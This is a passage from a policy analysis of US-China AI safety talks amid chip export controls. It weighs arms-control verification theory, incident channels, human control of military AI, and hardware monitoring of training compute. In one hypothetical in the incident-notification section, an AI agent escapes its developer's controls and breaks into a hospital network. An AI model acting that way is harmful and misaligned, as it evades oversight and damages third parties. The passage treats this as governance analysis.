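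| October 2025: expanded rare-earth controls and a new US tariff threat | No official talks | Nothing to interrupt |
| May 2026: US moves against chip purchases by Chinese companies' overseas units | AI protocol announced in the same month | No; the two sides agreed on a dialogue in September |
| November 2026: US rule on rented chips | Dialogue due and incident channel agreed but not defined | Leaders discussed AI three days later; no separate session reported |

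Only three of these shocks, in May 2024, May 2026 and November 2026, came when the governments were holding or planning AI talks. If each shock had a 30 percent chance of stopping them, the talks would still have survived all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so their survival doesn't rule out a considerable risk from the next shock.

The shocks also differed in size. The largest, the tariff war of 2025, came when there were no AI talks. The chip rule of November 2026 was a serious measure, but the tariff truce stayed in force. So nobody has yet seen what happens to AI talks when the whole economic relationship breaks down.

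The AI talks and the trade talks both continued after the November rule. The governments may have separated them, or the leaders' wish for calm may have protected both. Xi has a reason to want stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. If the trade truce collapsed and the AI talks continued, that would suggest the governments had separated them.

China's choice of retaliation is slightly better evidence that the AI talks are separate from the trade dispute. In December 2024 it answered chip controls with mineral controls and left the nuclear statement alone. In November 2026 its Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures, but Xi still discussed AI as planned. China may have chosen minerals, though, because restricting them does more harm. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and cancelling an AI dialogue that had barely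 begun would have hurt Washington much less. If the incident channel becomes valuable to the United States, China will also gain more by suspending it, as it did with climate and nuclear talks in disputes over Taiwan.

### One official for trade and AI

Bessent leads the American side in the economic talks with He Lifeng and has also become the main American spokesman on AI talks with China. His department helped draft the November chip curbs. In his speech on 10 November, he covered the AI dialogue, the incident channel, tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of farm goods, and said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple".

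At Geneva in 2024, by contrast, neither delegation came from the departments that ran the tariff talks. The negotiators for AI and trade are therefore less separate than they were. This arrangement has advantages, since Bessent has direct access to Trump and an established relationship with He Lifeng. A safety proposal that went through a junior diplomat might never reach either president.

It also gives both sides a chance to bargain. If He refused to discuss the incident channel until Washington eased its chip controls, Bessent would have the authority to offer something in return, which an AI specialist would not. If China broke off its economic consultations, the AI talks could lose their most senior regular contact. The channel's daily operation might be easier to protect if, as Triolo suggests, technical staff ran it from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

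Bessent does not control all of American policy. He had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about chip restrictions, but played down the disagreement after the summit, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing recognized that American agencies had "different practices" and was waiting patiently for Washington to decide what it wanted.

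#### "Nothing to do with competition"

In that interview, on 20 November, Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military AI. He said both sides agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation, and argued that this had "nothing to do with competition".

This is plausible as far as trade is concerned. Keeping a human in charge requires no chips or export licences, so neither tariffs nor export controls would stop either side from complying. Each government also has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war. The earlier promise about nuclear weapons offers some support, since neither government is known to have renounced it during the 2025 trade war.

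But military competition does affect the understanding. If automated systems can choose and strike targets faster than people can, a commander who waits for human approval may lose an advantage. A government that suspects its rival of removing human approval has a reason to do the same, and its suspicion would be very hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

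It is also uncertain how much they agreed on. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different standards. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. China's account does not mention limits on military systems. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff, Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". A commitment this vague can survive almost any trade dispute, because it would be hard to show that either side had broken it.

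Bessent's case for the wider AI dialogue ties it to competition with China. In May he said that the United States could talk because it was ahead, and in November he called its technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that reasoning, chip controls help make talks possible, and a narrowing lead could make Washington less willing to continue them. Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation in July, saying the United States had asked for the dialogue because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

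### Beijing's "re-escalation switch"

Zhao Minghao, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, described China's response to the chip rule as compartmentalization. He said Beijing was preserving the trade truce and keeping the AI dispute from affecting it, but had kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further.

The extension of 24 November supports the first part of his reading. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony would have returned automatically on 27 November, so China could have punished the United States by doing nothing. Instead it kept the ban from returning, eight days after a chip rule that it said violated the truce. This restraint is more notable because China had imposed the ban in 2024 in response to chip controls.

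The decision could have had other motives. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent critic of chip controls, had resigned shortly before the rule, and Trump lobbied the company to bring him back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought this had reassured Beijing that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. He also thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but could have announced it early to send Trump a message.

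Zhao described a separation between two economic issues, chip controls and the trade truce. He did not claim that Beijing had separated AI safety talks from either. His "switch" also makes the separation conditional, since China will keep the truce apart from the chip dispute only while American measures stay below a level it has not disclosed. Postponed linkage would be a more exact name for this. It gives Washington a reason to hold back, but Washington does not know which measure would lead China to link the two.

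The extension lasts only about six weeks. The mineral suspension will now expire on 10 January 2027, together with the tariff relief and the pause on China's additional rare-earth controls. The shared date may be just an administrative convenience, but it means the two governments must renew several concessions at once, and a dispute over one could endanger the rest.

They have plenty to argue about before then. Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year. It could lead to new tariffs, although people familiar with the plan say the total would stay within the levels agreed with China. Lawmakers are close to a deal to ban Chinese cars, and Democrats in the new Congress are likely to press for stricter chip controls. In early November, He and Greer were already exchanging complaints by video, about rare-earth deliveries on one side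 and American restrictions on the other, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026).

Brian Wong of Hong Kong University expects China to have options besides minerals if it retaliates, such as regulatory reviews of American companies and pressure on their access to the Chinese market. He did not list the AI dialogue among them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will probably have to decide whether to extend the truce.

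## Which AI safety agreements can be separated from the contest over the technology?

The United States and China can probably keep an AI agreement separate from their technology dispute if it only commits them to warning each other of accidents or keeping humans in charge of certain decisions. A limit on the computing power that companies use to train AI models would be much harder to keep separate, because each side would have to show the other where its chips are. Cold War missile treaties limited weapons that the superpowers never traded with each other, but an AI agreement may limit chips, models and research that American export controls target.

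Two theories of arms control help predict which agreements would run into this problem. Both concern what a state has to reveal to prove it is complying.

### When inspectors learn too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an arms race costs both sides money, because inspections that prove compliance can also reveal where a country is weak. The other side could exploit that knowledge in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

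In their model, one state could arm in secret and another tries to detect it. If an attempt to arm costs very little, the first state keeps the deal when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons. The cheater can lose as much as S if the attempt is detected or if it succeeds, because success also makes the weapons known.

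Suppose Belmar could arm against Arden, with λ = 0.2, S = 10 and G = 30. The condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 6, so Arden needs at least a 50 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If its satellites and spies provide only 30 percent, Belmar has to admit inspectors. But if detection above 40 percent meant inspectors learned so much about Belmar's defences that Arden would do better to exploit the knowledge than to keep the deal, no level of inspection would satisfy both states. If that threshold were 70 percent instead, any level between 50 and 70 percent would work. Faster arming makes the problem worse, because with λ = 0.3 Arden would need about an 86 percent chance of detection.

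The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether Belmar was complying. So the basic obstacle is the other information inspectors would gain.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They could not agree to limit air forces. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so France wanted inspectors, but Britain feared inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself, even after he had suspended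 the programmes, and American officials took this as evidence that he still had weapons to hide.

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can help. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized they could not accept such inspections on their own territory. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

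The model also covers economic conflict to some extent, since the inspecting state's possible responses include sanctions. Information about a rival's chips could help Washington write better export controls even if no one was considering war.

### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They classify 24 military technologies by how widely armies and the civilian economy use each one, and how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian uses.

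| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because the inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons are harder to regulate, since a spacecraft that removes debris could also remove a satellite, and inspecting it could reveal secrets about many other space systems. The Reagan administration gave these reasons in 1984 when it told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead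 zone" for technologies that are hard to tell apart from civilian ones and whose inspection could expose other military secrets.

They put AI in the same category. The difference between a military and a civilian system may exist only in its code, and a government that showed its code to a rival could expose much else. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A ban on certain attacks, for example, would not require inspecting the attacker's computers, but governments could respond only after an attack had done damage.

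This forecast mainly concerns limits on military AI, so it seems too broad when applied to AI safety agreements. If an agreement covered every very large training run, inspectors would not have to decide which ones were military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell army trucks from civilian ones. Verification would have been easier, but the governments would have lost the civilian value of the vehicles. A limit on all AI training would likewise restrict some of the most valuable companies in both countries.

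### Five agreements, from easiest to hardest

The table ranks five possible agreements by how difficult it would be to separate them from the technology dispute and still make them work.

| Agreement | What each side reveals | What crosses the border | How the other side checks | Trade measure most likely to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That an incident happened and what it threatens | Messages | Compares warnings with damage that later becomes known | Blacklisting the company responsible |
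| Human control of nuclear and major military decisions | Its general policy | Nothing | Has no good method | Almost none |
| Shared testing methods | Procedures and perhaps results | Documents, software, researchers | Repeats the tests on its own models | Technology licences, blacklists, visa bans |
| Joint limits on spread to third parties | Sales, customers and suspected smugglers | Customs data and intelligence | Traces chips and watches which models companies publish | Export controls that one party aims at the other |
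| Limits on training compute | The number, location and use of its chips | Inspectors and monitoring equipment | Counts chips and monitors their work | Chip controls and the hunt for smuggled chips |

#### Incident notification

A warning can be useful without explaining how a model works. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its controls and breaks into a hospital network in Texas. The hospital needs to know which computers the agent has reached and how to shut it out, but it doesn't need the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does.

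VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes what might trigger a warning through the channel the two governments agreed to create in September. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

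The agreement would enforce itself better for accidents than for attacks. A government has good reason to report an accident, because the victim might otherwise mistake it for an attack and retaliate, but it has no reason to report an attack that it ordered.

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Trade enforcement is one threat to that protection. If the Chinese company had trained its agent on smuggled chips, the warning could lead American investigators to the chips. A company that expected to be investigated, and possibly put on the export blacklist, might hide the accident from its own government. The channel could then lose much of its value even if neither government suspended it.

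#### Human control of military decisions

An agreement to keep a human in charge requires nothing from abroad, so it may be even easier to separate from trade than incident notification. It ranks second because the other side can hardly check compliance. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which a nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to show a rival.

This may not matter much for nuclear weapons. If G is no larger than S in the formula above, the condition holds even when τ is zero. A state that gains little by letting a machine launch its missiles has no need to cheat, so its rival has little need to inspect.

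Conventional weapons are different because automation can bring a real advantage in speed. G could then be well above S, and a promise without verification would not be enough. "Major military decisions" therefore rank much lower than nuclear launches, unless the two governments define them so narrowly that waiting for a human sacrifices little advantage.

#### Shared testing methods

The risk of the exchange on testing that Bessent announced in November depends on what the two countries share.

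Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared aim separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. They compare four areas of technical safety research for several risks:

- The work could make AI models more capable in general. For example, a common technique for training models on human feedback makes them safer but also more useful.
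- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon draw on sensitive knowledge about those weapons.
- It could give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both countries use.

Bucknall and colleagues find that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation. A protocol might specify how many times to repeat a test, who may stop it and what to record. Each country could then test its own models without sending them to the other or sharing the results. An agreement to exchange results would be more useful, but each side would have to trust the other to report them honestly.

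American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common partner for American authors in the field, although most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Trade rules can still interfere with this work. Researchers may have to check whether their partners are on sanctions lists and whether their subject is a controlled technology. American export controls generally do not apply to published research, so a new trade measure would be less likely to disrupt an exchange through published protocols than one that relied on private software or visits.

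#### What happened with nuclear safety technology

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both countries saw the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

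In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of a safety technology helps explain when states share it. Engineers who understand the idea of a simple lock can build their own. A complex safety system must fit a particular weapon, so experts from both countries have to work closely together and may reveal the weapon's design. Ding thinks this requires trust between the experts, which takes years to build. American and Russian laboratories built enough trust in the 1990s to work together on protecting Russia's nuclear weapons and material, but the United States did not share its advanced locks with China.

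The United States did cooperate with China on other nuclear subjects. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was new to these subjects and "eager to learn", while the United States led in all of them. That imbalance made the cooperation attractive to China but also easy for American critics to call a gift. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke down in the late 1990s amid American accusations that China had stolen weapon designs.

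Ding's argument suggests that the two countries could share a written testing protocol much like an early lock. A test that required Chinese experts to examine an unreleased American model would be more like an advanced lock. Verification research falls between the two, because both sides have to understand a monitoring device well enough to trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. CoCom's strict embargo was still in force, but the scientists needed only instruments for measuring explosions, not weapons technology.

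#### Joint limits on spread to third parties

The United States and China might both want to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists or hostile states. Their cooperation would resemble the nuclear suppliers' group of the 1970s, in which the Soviet Union joined countries that were restricting nuclear exports to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of countries to which exporters could send AI chips only with a licence from an international authority. Companies would document each transfer of chips and components along the supply chain, and inspectors could visit the factories.

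The Soviet Union had its own reactors, so it could help restrict sales to others without giving up much. China still wants foreign chips, including chips its companies rent in Malaysia and Thailand. If a joint list covered those countries, Beijing might have to help enforce controls like Washington's November rule against Chinese companies. Even a list limited to other buyers would require the two governments to tell each other whom they suspected of smuggling, and perhaps how they knew.

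The effects of a broken promise would also be hard to reverse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls would be difficult to protect against a country that later leaves the agreement. A power reactor needs fuel for decades, which gives its supplier some continuing influence, but a chip can work for years without the seller's help.

A limit on publishing dangerous models would be easier to separate from the chip dispute. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so the other government would see the violation without sending inspectors. The two governments would first need to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish, probably through shared tests. They would also have to avoid using the rule to restrict each other's exports. A government whose companies sell access to models without publishing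 the weights might use safety as a pretext to restrict a rival's free models.

### The compute cap

A compute cap would bar anyone from training a model with more than a fixed number of operations. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and training uses 40 percent of that, the chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run at the limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

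Inspectors would need to know whether a country was using its declared chips as it said, and whether it had undeclared chips. Most of the technical progress so far concerns declared chips.

#### Checking declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper finds that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but only after significant research progress.

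Some of that research is under way:

- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the electric current that a chip draws. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of trained models and work unrelated to AI. They include cases in which the operator hid training inside declared use. Such sensors might reveal the type of work without copying the data.
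- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, so that both sides can check it later. It is a schematic design.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes methods in which the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors then repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same result. It also covers a proposal to put a second processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it could record how much computing the chip had done.

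These methods aim to confirm compliance and reveal little else, as the missile sensor did for the INF Treaty. But each side would have to trust equipment inside its most valuable data centres, and Chinese and American officials would each suspect a monitor made by the other country of spying. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips might contain tracking or remote shutdown features, which the company denied. The equipment might also need an export licence, so Washington could accidentally block verification of an agreement it had signed.

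Another proposal would let a large training run start only if several parties approved it with cryptographic keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has built a prototype, and that designers have yet to decide what happens if one party does not respond. If the run were blocked, either government in a trade war could hold up the other's AI industry over tariffs by not responding. If the run could go ahead anyway, a government could lose its control over dangerous runs just by missing a message.

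*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have operators switch the chips off where other methods fall short, while inspectors or approved devices confirmed that they stayed off. This would be easier to verify but very expensive for the chips' owners.

#### Finding the others

If China declares its chips under a safety agreement, it could give the United States evidence for enforcing export controls. Suppose Chinese companies have 100,000 advanced chips, including 30,000 that they smuggled in. If China declares all of them, American officials can compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. They may learn which dealers diverted the chips, blacklist those dealers and close the route.

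If China declares only 70,000 chips, it protects its suppliers, but the other 30,000 could complete a training run at the limit in a little over three months. An American inspector who found some of them could not easily tell whether China was hiding a smuggling route or a forbidden training run. American officials faced a similar problem in Iraq, where what Saddam did for his own safety looked like evidence of a weapons programme.

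A compute cap is very hard to separate from export controls. The cap works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, but the importing side hides smuggled chips because the exporting side is looking for them. Stricter controls could make the inspectors' count less reliable by giving companies more reason to smuggle and hide chips.

Chips rented abroad cause a different problem, because inspectors in China will not find them. If a Chinese company trained a model in a Malaysian data centre, a cap that applied to each country's territory would miss the run, so the cap would have to apply to the company wherever it trained. Inspectors would then need the data centre's customer records, and probably Malaysia's permission to see them. The same records would show Washington where Chinese companies were getting computing power and which suppliers to target next.

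The United States would have secrets to protect too. Its data centres hold the weights and training methods of its leading AI companies, and some also do military work. If the agreement required equal access, Chinese inspectors would visit those sites. American companies that had lobbied for export controls to keep their lead over China would have a strong reason to oppose the inspections.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a country was complying. In an AI agreement, it would confirm that a country's total was correct and that no training run had exceeded the limit, without telling Washington where the chips came from. Both governments would have to believe that no spies had infiltrated the inspectorate, and the inspections in Iraq give them reason to doubt that.

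An agreement to restrict AI research might be even more intrusive than a compute cap, because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were working on, which industrial spies would also want to know. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed cap would gradually become less effective unless governments lowered it or also restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to verify such limits, and warns that work on verification could help evaders and that others could misuse the monitoring.

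### Would fear make exposure acceptable?

If both governments feared losing control of an advanced AI system, they could decide that exposing some chips and smuggling routes was less dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this fear would raise S, because the deal would prevent a disaster as well as an expensive race. It would also lower G, because a government gains little by secretly training a system it can't control. In the earlier example, Arden needed a detection rate of 50 percent. If G fell from 30 to 15, Arden would need only 12.5 percent, which its satellites and spies could already provide. Strong enough fear could therefore make intrusive inspections unnecessary as well as more acceptable.

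*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. In spring 2026, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, led officials to discuss an emergency channel.

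However, officials feared Mythos largely because they saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. A government that fears a rival's weapon may want one of its own, which raises G. Fear of losing control helps an agreement only if it outweighs the fear of falling behind, and one model can cause both. The alarm in 2026 produced plans for a dialogue and a warning channel, which required little exposure. In the same Los Angeles Times article, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that American policymakers had almost no appetite for formal talks with China on governing AI.

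Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical problems of inspection matter only once two rivals are seriously open to a deal. This is a fair criticism of much verification research, since a government that preferred to keep racing would not negotiate even with a perfect sensor available. But leaders may be unwilling to negotiate because they expect verification to be too burdensome, and less burdensome methods could change their minds.

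Leaders can also change their view of how much exposure would hurt. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership accepted inspections after deciding that its military had resisted them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's power. Chinese leaders might likewise decide that revealing smuggled chips would do little harm if their own factories could replace them. But Nvidia's sales records would not cover Chinese-made chips, so American inspectors would need access to the factories to know how many there were.

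## Should chip export controls be part of a bargain on AI safety?

A first agreement on AI safety can probably leave American chip controls alone, but an agreement to limit computing power may require the United States to relax them. Under such a limit, China would have to reveal its chips and accept a ceiling while it is behind, and it would want something in return. Relief from the controls is the obvious offer, but Beijing may not value it enough, Congress could cancel it, and Washington has already granted some of it for other purposes.

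### Keeping the controls off the table

Before the May 2026 Beijing summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any dialogue should be "narrowly focused on AI safety issues and not cover export controls". He wanted Washington to tighten the controls at the same time. In his view, Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology and will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He put the American lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could stretch it to 18 or 24 months. He argued that China might then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own.

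This approach keeps the controls out of the talks but still relies on them to change what China will accept. Chinese officials could fairly call it linkage that offers China nothing in return.

McGuire added a historical argument in CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day of the September summit. He found no case in which a trailing state accepted limits on its development of a critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race. The INF Treaty fits this pattern. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, after Gorbachev decided that his country could not afford the arms race. The Limited Test Ban Treaty fits less well, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. McGuire points out that the treaty put identical limits on both sides after each had tested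 extensively. It also let both keep testing underground, which suggests that a trailing state may accept a rule that leaves it room to catch up.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants to keep the controls and talk to China. In a September essay he called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development, and wrote that doing this globally "will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports.

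Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, explains the reasoning. American companies can slow down for safety only if China slows down too, and controls can slow China without its consent. On this view, the controls partly substitute for an agreement. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers, and China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. His commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

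Bessent took a similar position after the Shenzhen summit. He separated the understanding on military AI from competition and said that China's remote access to chips "has been curtailed", AsiaOne reports. But American officials have not kept the technology dispute entirely out of the safety talks. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports that the agenda for the September talks included Chinese distillation of American models and theft of intellectual property.

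### Trading them for limits or inspection

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" and to trade it away for a deal that binds both countries. Mark Beall made a narrower proposal in Townhall before Trump's May visit. He wanted Trump to use American control over inputs China needs as leverage to get guardrails on weaponized and runaway AI, while the two countries competed on everything else.

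China could also receive chips in exchange for accepting inspections. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby and McGuire discuss whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be a model for AI. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A comparable AI agreement might let a Chinese company buy advanced chips for a declared data centre if it allowed inspectors or monitoring devices on site.

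The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, could supply part of the system. It would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, as Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains. Location checks would help Washington catch smugglers, but they can't show what model a chip is training. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would also have to monitor what the chips were doing.

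Washington could instead let Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud companies, an option that Rhodium Group examines on commercial grounds. A cloud company can cut off a customer whose government breaks an agreement, whereas chips that China has bought keep working. But Beijing would find the offer less attractive for the same reason, since an American president could also stop the service during a tariff dispute.

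### China's objection to the controls

Chinese officials treat the controls as an obstacle to serious cooperation. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* describes this as a veiled criticism of the American ban on selling advanced chips. After Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

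China agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel while the chip controls were in force, so the controls have not prevented all cooperation. The objection is more convincing for limits on AI development. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Chinese officials could see a limit negotiated under tight chip controls as a second way to keep their country behind.

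Global Times also claims that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This could happen if developers short of chips used the ones they had for training and neglected safety tests. But the argument works only if developers would use extra chips for safety, and they might train larger models instead. Mint reports that China's AI builders and regulators don't intend to slow down while the United States is ahead, so lifting the controls would remove a grievance but wouldn't necessarily lead to limits on AI development.

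In September 2026, the Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposed a more modest framework, a minimum that could survive continued competition. It would not have to wait for Washington to lift the controls. It fits McGuire's wish for narrow talks, but not his hope of using tighter controls to make China accept more later.

### Does China want the chips?

In December 2025 the Trump administration began allowing sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to China. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million for 2026, but Beijing indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. By November 2026 Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders". Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected the Chinese government to make customers keep using chips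 from Huawei, the country's main producer, and buy foreign ones only to fill gaps. It notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the American controls.

Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia. Hindustan Times reports that the leading laboratories built their main models with its chips, often rented in Malaysia or Indonesia. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese customers wanted. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. The AI company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing a model in July, and in November its competitor DeepSeek restricted use of its chatbot to free up chips for training. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said shortages had slowed their research.

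These facts are compatible because the companies want the best chip available this year, while the government wants Huawei to have enough customers to improve. The government would conduct the negotiations, and it has already refused chips that its companies had ordered.

How much China would concede therefore depends heavily on the kind of relief offered. Letting it buy more H200s would probably win few concessions on safety. Access to Nvidia's best chips, even rented ones, would be worth more to China, and advanced chipmaking equipment might be worth most because it would help China make its own chips. But once China could replace American chips with its own, the United States would have little left to withhold.

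Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese companies under two policies. Under the first, Chinese companies can rent computing power through American cloud providers. Under the second, the United States strictly enforces the controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2030 with managed rental | US advantage in 2030 with strict enforcement |
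|---|---|---|
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Strict enforcement of the export controls would more than triple the American advantage if Chinese production grew slowly, but would increase it by only about two-thirds if production grew quickly. A Chinese government that was confident in its factories would therefore concede little to have the controls eased. That confidence may be rising. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says his company is using its own chips for its next models, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

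Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, replies that Beijing has already decided to steal the technology or build it. In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), Mallaby argues that the controls have failed. If he is right, Washington would lose little by relaxing them, but Beijing would have little reason to make concessions in return.

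### Can Beijing trust an offer of relief?

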